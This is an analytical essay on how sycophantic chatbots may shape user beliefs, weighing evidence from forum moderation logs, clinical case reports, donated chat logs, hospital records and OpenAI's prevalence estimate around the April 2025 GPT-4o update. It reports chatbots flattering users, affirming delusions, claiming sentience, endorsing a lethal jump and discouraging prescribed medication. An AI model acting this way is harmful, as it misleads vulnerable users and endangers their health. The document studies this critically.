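# Using platform trace data to measure how sycophantic chatbots shift user beliefs and behaviour

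## The question, the basic terms and the path from chatbot to forum post

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT often agree with their users, praise them or take their side more than the facts or the users' own interests warrant. Researchers call this sycophancy. It became a public issue in spring 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them.

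That same spring, the moderators of r/accelerate, a pro-AI Reddit community, announced that they had banned over 100 people who believed that they had made an incredible discovery or had "created a god or become a god", according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. That July, LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, published *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*, a guide for newcomers whose chatbot had taken a name, claimed to be conscious or helped them make a supposed breakthrough. An AI-reinforced delusion is a false, firmly held belief that conversations with a chatbot appear to have started, strengthened or shaped. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis.

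The dates alone do not establish that the flattering model produced these users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), and some people in a group that large will hold grandiose beliefs whatever the model does. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay based on a reading of hundreds of Reddit accounts, also puts the start of the surge at the beginning of April, some three weeks before the update.

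### What counts as sycophancy

Early measurements of sycophancy mostly counted agreement with explicit false claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) broadened the definition to include affirming the user's actions, views and self-image. For example, a chatbot that tells a user who fears they did something wrong "You did what's right for you" contradicts what the user said but still flatters them. By this measure, eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The broader definition suits forum records better because a grand theory of consciousness can rarely be reduced to one checkable claim.

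A broad definition of sycophancy makes it hard to distinguish from kindness. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets all three of its conditions. The user must have signalled a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the reply must move towards it; and that move must make the reply less accurate, less critical of premises, less well calibrated or less likely to give a needed correction. Under this definition, warmth, politeness and honest agreement are not sycophantic on their own. Li and colleagues have so far tried the definition on only 48 items, so nobody knows how well different annotators would agree on thousands of real conversations.

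Experiments give some support for treating warmth and sycophancy as separate. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of replies (human-like and warm, or machine-like and neutral) independently of their content. Tone did not significantly change how right participants thought they had been in a quarrel, but affirmation did. Warmth and sycophancy are harder to separate in training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models given extra training in warmth had error rates 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals on ordinary questions, and 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier may therefore also make it more sycophantic, and researchers who later study its users would see both changes on the same date.

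Sycophancy is also different from factual error. A chatbot that invents the same reference for everyone is making a mistake that doesn't depend on what the user thinks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) distinguishes such hallucinations, which introduce falsehoods, from sycophancy, which biases the selection of replies towards what the user already believes and can mislead even when every reply is true. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) excludes errors caused by ignorance by counting only cases in which the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. *BASIL* (2025) adds that a user's objection may contain real evidence, and that a model that changes its answer for that reason is reasoning properly.

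Role-play is hard to distinguish from sincere belief because the transcripts can look identical. When a user asks a chatbot to speak as an awakened machine, the reply misleads nobody as long as the user treats it as a game. But users can stop treating it as one. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* quotes a user who took the chatbot's consciousness as a working premise, asked leading questions, received leading answers and ended up in a mental health facility. A forum post in the voice of a machine spirit is therefore weak evidence of belief unless something else in the record shows that its author means it.

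### Why training on approval can produce it

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust it in a phase called post-training. People, or other models standing in for them, compare or rate replies, and a reward model learns to predict those ratings. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, the chatbot can learn to favour such replies.

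Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it will. In an idealised version of the training, each possible reply ends up with a probability proportional to

old probability × exp(β × reward),

where β stands for the strength of the training pressure. Suppose that a model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its replies before this training, and that every endorsing reply scores one point more than every correcting one. With β = 1, endorsing replies gain weight by a factor of about 2.7, and their share rises from 20% to about 40%. Had the correcting replies scored one point more, the share would have fallen to about 8%. A model that never endorses the belief to begin with has nothing to amplify.

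Whether training on approval pushes a model towards flattery depends on which replies the reward favours. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies endorsing the user's claim and 64 correcting it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the best-scoring of many replies, endorsement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Training on approval therefore pushes a sizeable minority of conversations towards flattery.

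How strongly human raters favour agreement is less clear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that a match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, although raters also favoured truthful replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in three large collections of ratings. The share of comparisons won by the more agreeable reply exceeded the share won by the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These margins were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

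Their data show a different pattern for unsound moral or interpersonal claims. The margin reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on replies to their own prompts, but was 3.4 points in a collection from crowdworkers and slightly negative in one that drew annotators from five countries. This fits a remark by the AI researcher John Schulman, quoted in Lambert (2025), *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. The three collections also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

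ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects ratings of this kind. For the April update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had also run an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some users receive a new version of a product while others keep the old one. The users who tried the new model liked it, as one would expect with a flattering model, and this helps explain why the test did not reveal the problem.

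Approval explains only part of the behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly available models at successive stages of training. Models with no post-training already leaned towards an answer that somebody in the prompt endorsed. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every post-trained version. A chatbot with no sycophancy may therefore be hard to find, and in practice researchers compare more sycophantic chatbots with less sycophantic ones.

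### Trace data, exposure and confounders

Trace data are records that ordinary use of a platform produces, such as posts, submissions, removals and bans, rather than records collected for research. One useful source is a forum's moderation queue, the list of new posts or users waiting for a moderator to accept or reject them. Such records are dated, cover people no researcher recruited, and include conduct that no ethics board would let an experimenter provoke. But they contain little detail about each person. For example, r/accelerate's figure of "over 100" bans does not show which model a banned person had used, for how long, or what that person believed beforehand.

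The missing item is exposure, which here means contact with a chatbot of a given degree of sycophancy rather than chatbot use in general. Two people who spend the same number of hours with chatbots may differ widely in exposure, even if they use the same release. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI also reported that stored memories of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. The date of a post and the name of a model therefore give only a rough indication of how sycophantic the chatbot was towards the person who wrote the post.

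A confounder is something that affects both exposure and outcome, or changes at the same time as the exposure, so that its effect can be mistaken for the exposure's. Interest in mysticism is a plausible confounder. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* lists it among the strongest predictors of who became involved, and people who ask a chatbot leading spiritual questions are also likely to get more affirming answers. News coverage is another, because if it grew in the weeks around the update, it could have sent people to forums and made moderators more alert even if the model had no effect.

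The best remedy short of a deliberate trial is a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes some people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their outcomes. A famous example is the London cholera epidemic of 1854, when two companies piped water to many of the same streets south of the Thames. One had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage two years earlier, while the other still drew from the polluted stretch. Neighbours therefore drank different water for reasons unrelated to their health, and the physician John Snow found a death rate more than eight times as high in the houses with the polluted supply.

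OpenAI's update resembles this in that the company did not change the model because of what any particular user believed. But it rolled out the new version across all of ChatGPT within two days, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar users who kept the old one.

### The effect in question

Take a population of chatbot users and one belief or action, say the conviction of having awakened a conscious machine. The effect of sycophancy on it is

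the share who would hold the belief under a more sycophantic model − the share who would hold it under a less sycophantic model,

with the same people and the same amount of use in both cases. If 12 in 100,000 would hold it under one model and 9 in 100,000 under the other, the effect is 3 in 100,000, or 300 additional people among ten million users. Nobody can observe both shares directly, because a person who spent a given week with one model did not spend that week with the other. Researchers have to estimate the missing half from other people or other periods, and confounders do their damage there.

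The effect of a chatbot's sycophancy is different from the effect of having a chatbot at all. Almost any chatbot will discuss a person's private theory of physics at length and help write it up. If such theories become more common as chatbots spread, a less sycophantic model might do little to prevent this. A comparison of users with non-users combines the two effects, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether retraining the model would help.

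Holding the amount of use constant leaves out any harm that arises because flattery keeps people talking for longer. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the sycophantic model, so flattery may increase use. A study can also estimate the larger, total effect, which includes harm from extra use, provided it reports the two estimates separately.

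There is a theoretical reason to expect an effect even on careful people. Batista and Griffiths imagine a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. From some initial data d₀ the user arrives at a hypothesis h\* and tells the chatbot about it. An impartial source would answer with examples drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one draws them from p(d | h\*), that is, from the examples one would expect if h\* were true. After n examples the user's log-belief in any hypothesis h is, apart from a constant,

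log p(h | d₀) + log p(d₁ | h) + … + log p(dₙ | h).

Since every example came from h\*, the sum increasingly favours h\* whether it is true or false. The user becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth. Averaged over many such users, belief does not shift towards any hypothesis. The argument assumes that the user treats the replies as independent evidence, so someone who discounts a flatterer's replies would avoid this effect. The argument also suggests that sycophancy might increase the number of people who are sure of their odd ideas without changing the number who hold them.

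Certainty is a belief, and beliefs can change without a matching change in what people write or do. Cheng and colleagues measured these separately. After a live chat about a real conflict, participants who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others, while their willingness to repair the relationship was only 10% lower. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

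Forum posts, like the letters, are a form of expression. A chatbot that drafts a manifesto in a minute changes what its user publishes, regardless of what the user believes. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes accounts on which the chatbot came to write almost every comment. Offline behaviour, such as giving up medication, appears in the data only when somebody mentions it.

### From conversation to counted case

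The same essay describes a typical course of events in 2025. In April a user, often with a long-dormant Reddit account, comes to believe that an AI has awakened. In May the user introduces it on forums devoted to AI sentience, usually several at once. Manifestos and other projects follow in June, and by July the chatbot may be writing nearly everything posted under the user's name. This is one observer's reconstruction, not a sample, and the timing varied a good deal between users. If it is roughly right, though, a post from June may stem from a conversation in April.

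Most people who talk to a chatbot never get that far. The number whom a forum's moderators end up counting is a product:

cases seen = users × share who develop the belief × share who write it up × share who post on this forum × share the moderators recognise.

Each share is a fraction of the people who remain after the previous step. A case is a person rather than a post, because one person may post the same text in a dozen places. The equation holds by definition, so it can't show what caused a rise in the count, but it includes every factor that could raise it. In the invented figures below, the count triples while the share of people who develop the belief stays the same.

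| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000,000 | 15,000,000 | × 1.5 |
| Share who develop the belief | 0.1% | 0.1% | none |
| Share who write it up | 10% | 10% | none |
| Share who post on this forum | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Share the moderators recognise | 50% | 62.5% | × 1.25 |
| Cases seen | 25 | 75 | × 3 |

Each of these shifts is plausible. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, an essay from July 2025, cites an estimate of 122 million daily users and argues that the reports show signs of a moral panic, because some cases are bound to occur at that scale. Even if the rate of cases per user stays constant, more users will produce more cases. The share of people who write up their idea can grow simply because a chatbot does the writing.

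The share of users who reach a particular forum depends partly on routing, the chatbot's own advice about where to post. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* mentions that a chatbot may have recommended LessWrong by name. If a new model version recommends it more often, LessWrong's count rises and some other forum's may fall. Moderators also affect where people post. According to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, ordinary Reddit communities shut such posts down fairly quickly, which often prompted users to found their own.

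Recognition changes with publicity. 404 Media notes that this type of delusion began to attract attention in early May 2025, and a moderator who has read about it will spot cases that would earlier have passed for ordinary eccentricity. The same moderator may also start to count people who only used a chatbot to polish their English. A real tally includes these false alarms, but the identity does not account for them.

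Only the second factor, the share who develop the belief, concerns belief. A rise in that share need not equal the effect of sycophancy, because newcomers to ChatGPT may be more prone to such beliefs than earlier users were, or may use it more heavily. A more sycophantic model could also raise the shares who write up and post their idea, by assuring them that it deserves an audience. This effect on expression and behaviour would look the same in a forum's total as an effect on belief.

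## What reports of AI-reinforced delusions establish

A chatbot could start a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. It could also make an existing delusion firmer, longer-lasting or more dangerous. Or it could supply only the theme, so that someone who would have believed the television was sending them messages believes instead that ChatGPT is. All three cases produce a person with strange beliefs about AI and a long chat history. But if chatbots only supply themes, more people will think they have awakened a machine without any increase in the number who are ill.

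### Testimony, press reports and lawsuits

A first-person forum post establishes little more than that somebody published it. Readers cannot check the writer's medical history or see the rest of their conversation with the chatbot, and the post itself may be AI-generated. Gathering many accounts with the same set of questions makes them easier to compare but does not help anyone verify them.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel chatbots harmed them. The group collected the accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. About half came from the affected people, and the rest from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusions. In 58 of these the beliefs were grandiose,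 in 47 the person thought the AI was conscious, and in 50 the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs.

Short written accounts gave the clinicians limited information. Two raters working separately agreed in 71% of accounts on whether delusions were present, a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. First-hand and second-hand accounts differed by 54 percentage points in how often they mentioned social isolation. The form for relatives and friends asked directly about isolation and about whether the person had called the AI conscious, which may have made these respondents more likely to mention both.

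Only 86 accounts included a date for the onset of harm, mostly between April and September 2025. This timing fits the sycophantic update of April 2025, but Morrin and colleagues point out that it also fits growing chatbot use and the introduction of memory across chats that same month. The form opened in August 2025, so recent events were probably over-represented.

Press accounts can be checked more thoroughly than survey answers, because journalists can interview relatives, read logs and confirm events such as a hospital stay. In a review of five press cases, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother with no psychiatric history who asked ChatGPT for marriage advice in March 2025. She later asked whether it could reach other planes of reality, as with a Ouija board. It answered that "the guardians are responding right now", and she came to believe that one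 guardian was her true partner. Her conversations began a month before the April update, so the update cannot have started them, although earlier versions may have been sycophantic too. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a New York accountant who became convinced that he was living in a simulation. ChatGPT assured him that if he jumped from a 19-storey building truly believing he could fly, he would not fall. His delusion lifted after he asked it follow-up questions.

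Such reports establish that these exchanges occur, but not how often. Newspapers pick severe cases in which somebody blames a chatbot, so they are unlikely to cover a person who saw a doctor in time because of a chatbot's advice. Clinicians' recollections have the same limitation. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences to the New York Times.

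Lawsuits have a similar problem, because a legal complaint on its own is one party's account, written to argue that the chatbot caused the harm. Jutla and colleagues count seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT caused psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide. The US Federal Trade Commission had also received seven consumer complaints about delusions and paranoia. A case that reaches trial may yield better evidence than any newspaper report, because a court can compel a company to hand over complete logs and the other side can challenge the claims.

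### Clinical case reports

A case report adds a doctor's examination, a medical history and sometimes the chat log. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", with no history of psychosis or mania. After a 36-hour "sleep deficit" on call, she began using GPT-4o and tried to find out whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. Through another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, that she was not crazy and that she was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with her brother.

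The log shows that the chatbot encouraged her belief before she was admitted. It is much harder to say whether she would have stayed well without it. Pierre and colleagues list other possible contributors: she was short of sleep, took a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and described a longstanding tendency to magical thinking.

Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a symptom may stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away and, where it is safe, restart it to see whether the symptom returns. Ms. A's history loosely resembles such a test, but too much changed at once to isolate the chatbot's effect. Her delusions cleared in hospital, where doctors gave her an antipsychotic and withheld her stimulant. They returned three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had resumed long chatbot sessions,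 and she had lost sleep because of air travel.

She was also using a different model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that chatbots played only a coincidental role. They still conclude from the earlier log that GPT-4o helped to form the original delusion.

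*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He talked at length with ChatGPT, which told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and might be "a prototype for what's next". Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of his mania and call the chatbot's contribution speculative.

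The transcript is better evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment. The chatbot discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency department had prescribed, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. People in a manic state often refuse medication, so he might have refused it without that advice, but the reason he gave suggests that the advice contributed. A chatbot could therefore do harm by delaying treatment even if it had no part in starting the illness.

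The man later recalled giving the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional. Researchers with a full transcript could repeat this check systematically. This would show how a less sycophantic model would have replied, but not what the man would then have believed.

Physical illness can also make these cases harder to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. When she arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations, she also had a low-grade fever, a racing heart, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia. Doctors are more likely to publish a case like this when the transcript is striking, so the number of case reports is a poor measure of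 how common such cases are.

### Donated chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about the conversations. The researchers obtained the chat histories of 19 people, with 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants answered an online survey, open from September 2025 to January 2026, for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers advertised it through a private social media site, public announcements and word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded eight logs in languages other than English, logs in formats that were hard to process and logs without evidence of delusions.

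To describe the messages, the team read samples of the logs and drew up a list of recurring behaviours. They started with 53 and reduced these to 28 codes, some for users' messages and others for the chatbot's. Six of the codes counted as sycophancy:

- summarising what the user had said in order to signal understanding;
- affirming or encouraging the user's views;
- dismissing evidence against the user's preferred story;
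- claiming that other people admired the user;
- attributing grand or cosmic significance to the user or the conversation;
- claiming to understand the user as nobody else did.

There were nearly 400,000 messages, too many for people to read closely, so a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, coded them. It rated how well each code fitted each message from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match. The researchers then coded 560 messages by hand without seeing the model's answers. The model agreed with the human majority 78% of the time, a kappa of 0.57. Agreement among the humans was only slightly higher, at 0.61 on a similar scale. The model did far worse on some codes, with a kappa of 0.08 on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

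This method classified most of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. The share is given as more than 80% in the paper's introduction, but as more than 70% in its chart, which averages across participants, and in Moore and colleagues' online summary. Chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the chat in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.

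The headline share is hard to interpret. First, reflective summaries alone made up 36.3% of chatbot messages, and a tactful listener also restates what people say. Under the stricter definition from Li and colleagues, a summary would count as sycophantic only if it moved towards the user's view and was worse for it, for instance less accurate. Second, the researchers did not apply the codes to ordinary conversations. If 65% of chatbot messages were sycophantic there too, a figure of 70% or 80% among people with delusions would mean much less than if the usual share were 20%.

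The team also tested whether more of the conversation followed a message when a given code was present, allowing for how far into the conversation each message fell. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot claimed sentience or ascribed grand significance to the user. These behaviours may keep people talking, but users already absorbed in the relationship may both invite such messages and stay longer. Moore and colleagues leave both explanations open.

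The order of messages gives some indication of whether the user or the chatbot leads. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. So the chatbots readily followed the user's lead. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a companion study, models how users and chatbots amplify each other's false beliefs. It also draws on 19 people, many of them from the Human Line Project, and on almost the same number of messages, so its results do not independently confirm these findings.

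We cannot tell from the logs whether one model is more dangerous than another. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats and GPT-5 for 12%, and the researchers could not determine which model nine participants had used. GPT-5's messages also contained sycophancy and delusional content, but there were too few of them to compare the two models. Even with more data, any difference between the models might reflect differences between the people who sought out or stayed with GPT-4o and those who moved on.

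The logs also can't show how common these delusions are. Nobody knows how many users the 19 volunteers represent, and the researchers deliberately excluded logs without delusions, so everyone in the sample had them. A study of this kind can describe what happens in conversations that go wrong, but it would need logs from people who did not develop delusions to test whether sycophancy is a cause.

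### Patient records

Hospital records include every patient, whether or not a chatbot played any part, so the denominator is known. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist who had warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, studied such records with two colleagues at Aarhus University. They used records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. These services had contact with 53,974 patients from September 2022 to 12 June 2025, and staff wrote more than 10 million notes about them.

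The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each that ChatGPT had suggested, such as "chatbox" and "Chat GTP". They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read every note independently and settled disagreements by discussion. For 38 patients, the notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Of these, 11 had delusions, 6 had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and 5 had eating disorders, with smaller numbers in other categories. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed to help their mental health, such as for companionship or to learn about their illness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

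The patient notes don't establish that harm is slightly more common than benefit, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and had more reason to write about one that appeared in a patient's delusions than one that had cheered somebody up. Only 0.2% of patients had notes that mentioned a chatbot, and surely far more used one. Aarhus University's announcement of the study, *New research*, reports a clear increase over time in notes that mention potentially harmful use, but rising chatbot use or greater awareness among staff would produce the same trend.

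The definition of harm was also broad enough to include delusions that were merely about a chatbot. A patient who believed that ChatGPT was spying on them could qualify even if it had never flattered them.

A larger American study drew this distinction more carefully. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, which left 73 after they discarded incidental matches. In 28 of these, the notes described chatbot use that had worsened the psychosis. Another 17 had used chatbots for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but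 no documented chatbot use.

Of the 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients whose use was neutral. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, doctors may take a fuller history during a first episode and so hear about chatbot use more often.

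### OpenAI's estimate

Companies can see conversations that never reach a clinic or a newspaper. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu cites this estimate alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed. With that many users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week.

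OpenAI produced the estimate by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, having outside clinicians review the guides, and using a detection system to flag matching conversations in real traffic. The company called the result an initial analysis and warned that it might change materially as its methods improved.

The main difficulty is false alarms, which OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. Suppose that 20 users in every 100,000 are in such a state, and that the system detects 16 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of everybody else, that adds 50 people, for a total of 66 in 100,000, or about 0.07%. About three-quarters of those flagged would be false alarms. These error rates are invented, since OpenAI gave none with its estimate, but they show how even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real cases when a condition is rare. The system may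 also have missed many people, so the true share could be higher than the estimate.

Even if the share were accurate, it would not measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because it would include people such as someone with long-standing schizophrenia who asks for help with frightening thoughts. The article also gives only one figure, from October 2025, when GPT-5 was already the default model. Without an equivalent figure for the weeks before and during the April update, readers cannot tell whether the update changed anything. Bergson and colleagues were still using the October figure for comparison a year later, when ChatGPT had grown to about 900 million weekly users.

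They write that their own estimate, 0.013%, "converges" with OpenAI's. The Danish figure, 0.07%, is even closer to OpenAI's. But the shares measure different things, so neither similarity is evidence that the estimates agree.

| Setting | Out of | Share with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Denmark | All psychiatric patients over nearly three years | Notes compatible with harm from a chatbot | 0.07% |
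| Vanderbilt | All mental health patients over more than three years | Notes of chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 0.013% |
| ChatGPT | All users active in one week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 0.07% |

### How many cases would occur anyway

Psychosis was common long before chatbots. Population studies in many countries find roughly 25 new cases per 100,000 people a year. If the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025 had developed psychosis at that rate, the expected number would have been

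500,000,000 × 25 / 100,000 = 125,000 first episodes a year,

or about 340 a day, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anybody. Every one of these people would have been a chatbot user who became psychotic. The calculation is rough. Users may be younger than the general population, which would raise the figure, since psychosis often begins in early adulthood. It also leaves out relapses and the much larger number of people who hold odd beliefs without being ill.

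This puts numbers to the argument in *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* that some cases are bound to occur at such a scale. The usual reply is that, although coincidence explains why there are cases, it doesn't explain why they resemble one another, with so many people announcing that a machine has awakened. It also doesn't explain the transcripts, in which chatbots encourage the beliefs.

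The reply only partly succeeds. A transcript of a chatbot validating a delusion doesn't show that the validation affected the illness, because a sycophantic chatbot would validate the delusion either way. If one in a hundred of those 125,000 people discussed their emerging beliefs at length with a chatbot that readily agreed, there would be 1,250 alarming transcripts a year, more than four times the number of people in the Human Line accounts, the donated logs and the harmful cases from both hospital systems combined.

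A log would be more telling if it showed the chatbot introducing the false idea and a sceptical user gradually accepting it. The published cases are more mixed. Ms. A went looking for her brother, and Allyson asked about other planes of reality before the chatbot mentioned any guardians. In both cases, the user supplied the premise and the chatbot added details that made it more convincing. A log may also begin too late to show where an idea came from, because logs often omit part of a person's history with chatbots, as Moore and colleagues note.

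The shared content is stronger evidence that chatbots shape what people believe, but delusions have long drawn on the technology of the day. In 1919, psychiatrists were already describing patients who felt controlled by an "influencing machine". At Vanderbilt, the number of patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use equalled the number whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened. Some patients in the first group may have used chatbots without telling anyone, but AI can evidently enter a delusion through the news or ordinary conversation. Similar content across cases is therefore at least as consistent with chatbots supplying themes for delusions as with chatbots making healthy people ill.

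A large effect could also go undetected in this kind of evidence. If sycophancy raised the number of first episodes among ChatGPT users by 10%, 12,500 more people a year would have one. A collection of 185 volunteered accounts would probably look much the same with or without those extra cases.

### Starting, worsening or supplying the theme

The Vanderbilt study comes closest to separating the possible roles of a chatbot. Two raters sorted the 28 cases of chatbot-worsened psychosis using categories proposed by other researchers. In 3 cases, they judged the chatbot to be a "catalyst", meaning that it brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. In 18, they judged it to be an "amplifier", meaning that it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In 6, they judged it to be the "object" of the delusion, and one case fitted no category.

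Worsening was thus six times as common as starting, even though 17 of the 28 patients were in their first episode. These findings are compatible because psychosis often develops over weeks or months before anybody seeks treatment, so a first-episode patient can have had symptoms before the chatbot began to reinforce them. For the same reason, "new-onset" in a case report does not establish that a chatbot started the illness.

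The raters assigned these categories by reading notes that other clinicians had written for other purposes. They agreed on 83% of cases, but they could agree about a cause and still be wrong. Calling a chatbot a catalyst implies that the patient would have stayed well without it, which clinical notes can't show. The claim that a chatbot made a patient worse is somewhat easier to support, particularly where a log contains advice that the patient then followed, as in the case of the patient who refused olanzapine.

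The dates do not connect the cases to sycophancy either. Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and Bergson and colleagues note that this coincides with that model's known sycophancy. But 57% of the study period came after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there, and chatbot use was growing throughout. The months after the release also include GPT-4o's first year, the flattering April update and the move to GPT-5. Twenty-eight cases over more than three years are too few to separate these phases, let alone to detect a change within the few days that the update lasted.

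## Counting cases in submission logs and moderation queues

The Vanderbilt study found 28 cases of chatbot-worsened psychosis in more than three years. In June 2025, LessWrong's moderators counted about twice that many rejected posts every week from new users who had discovered something strange while talking to a chatbot. These posts are not diagnoses, and many of the users may have been well. But there are enough posts to compare one month with another, and anyone can read them because LessWrong publishes what it rejects.

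### What the rejection log contains

LessWrong moderators review every new user's first post or comment before it appears on the site. Since spring 2023, they have kept the rejected ones in a public log, usually with a reason, so that outsiders can check whether they judge fairly. *[New] Rejected Content Section*, which announced the log, says that obvious spam goes through a separate process. Before the log, moderators often approved weak posts, downvoted them and left readers to do the same, so a low number of rejections in those years doesn't mean that few people were submitting odd theories.

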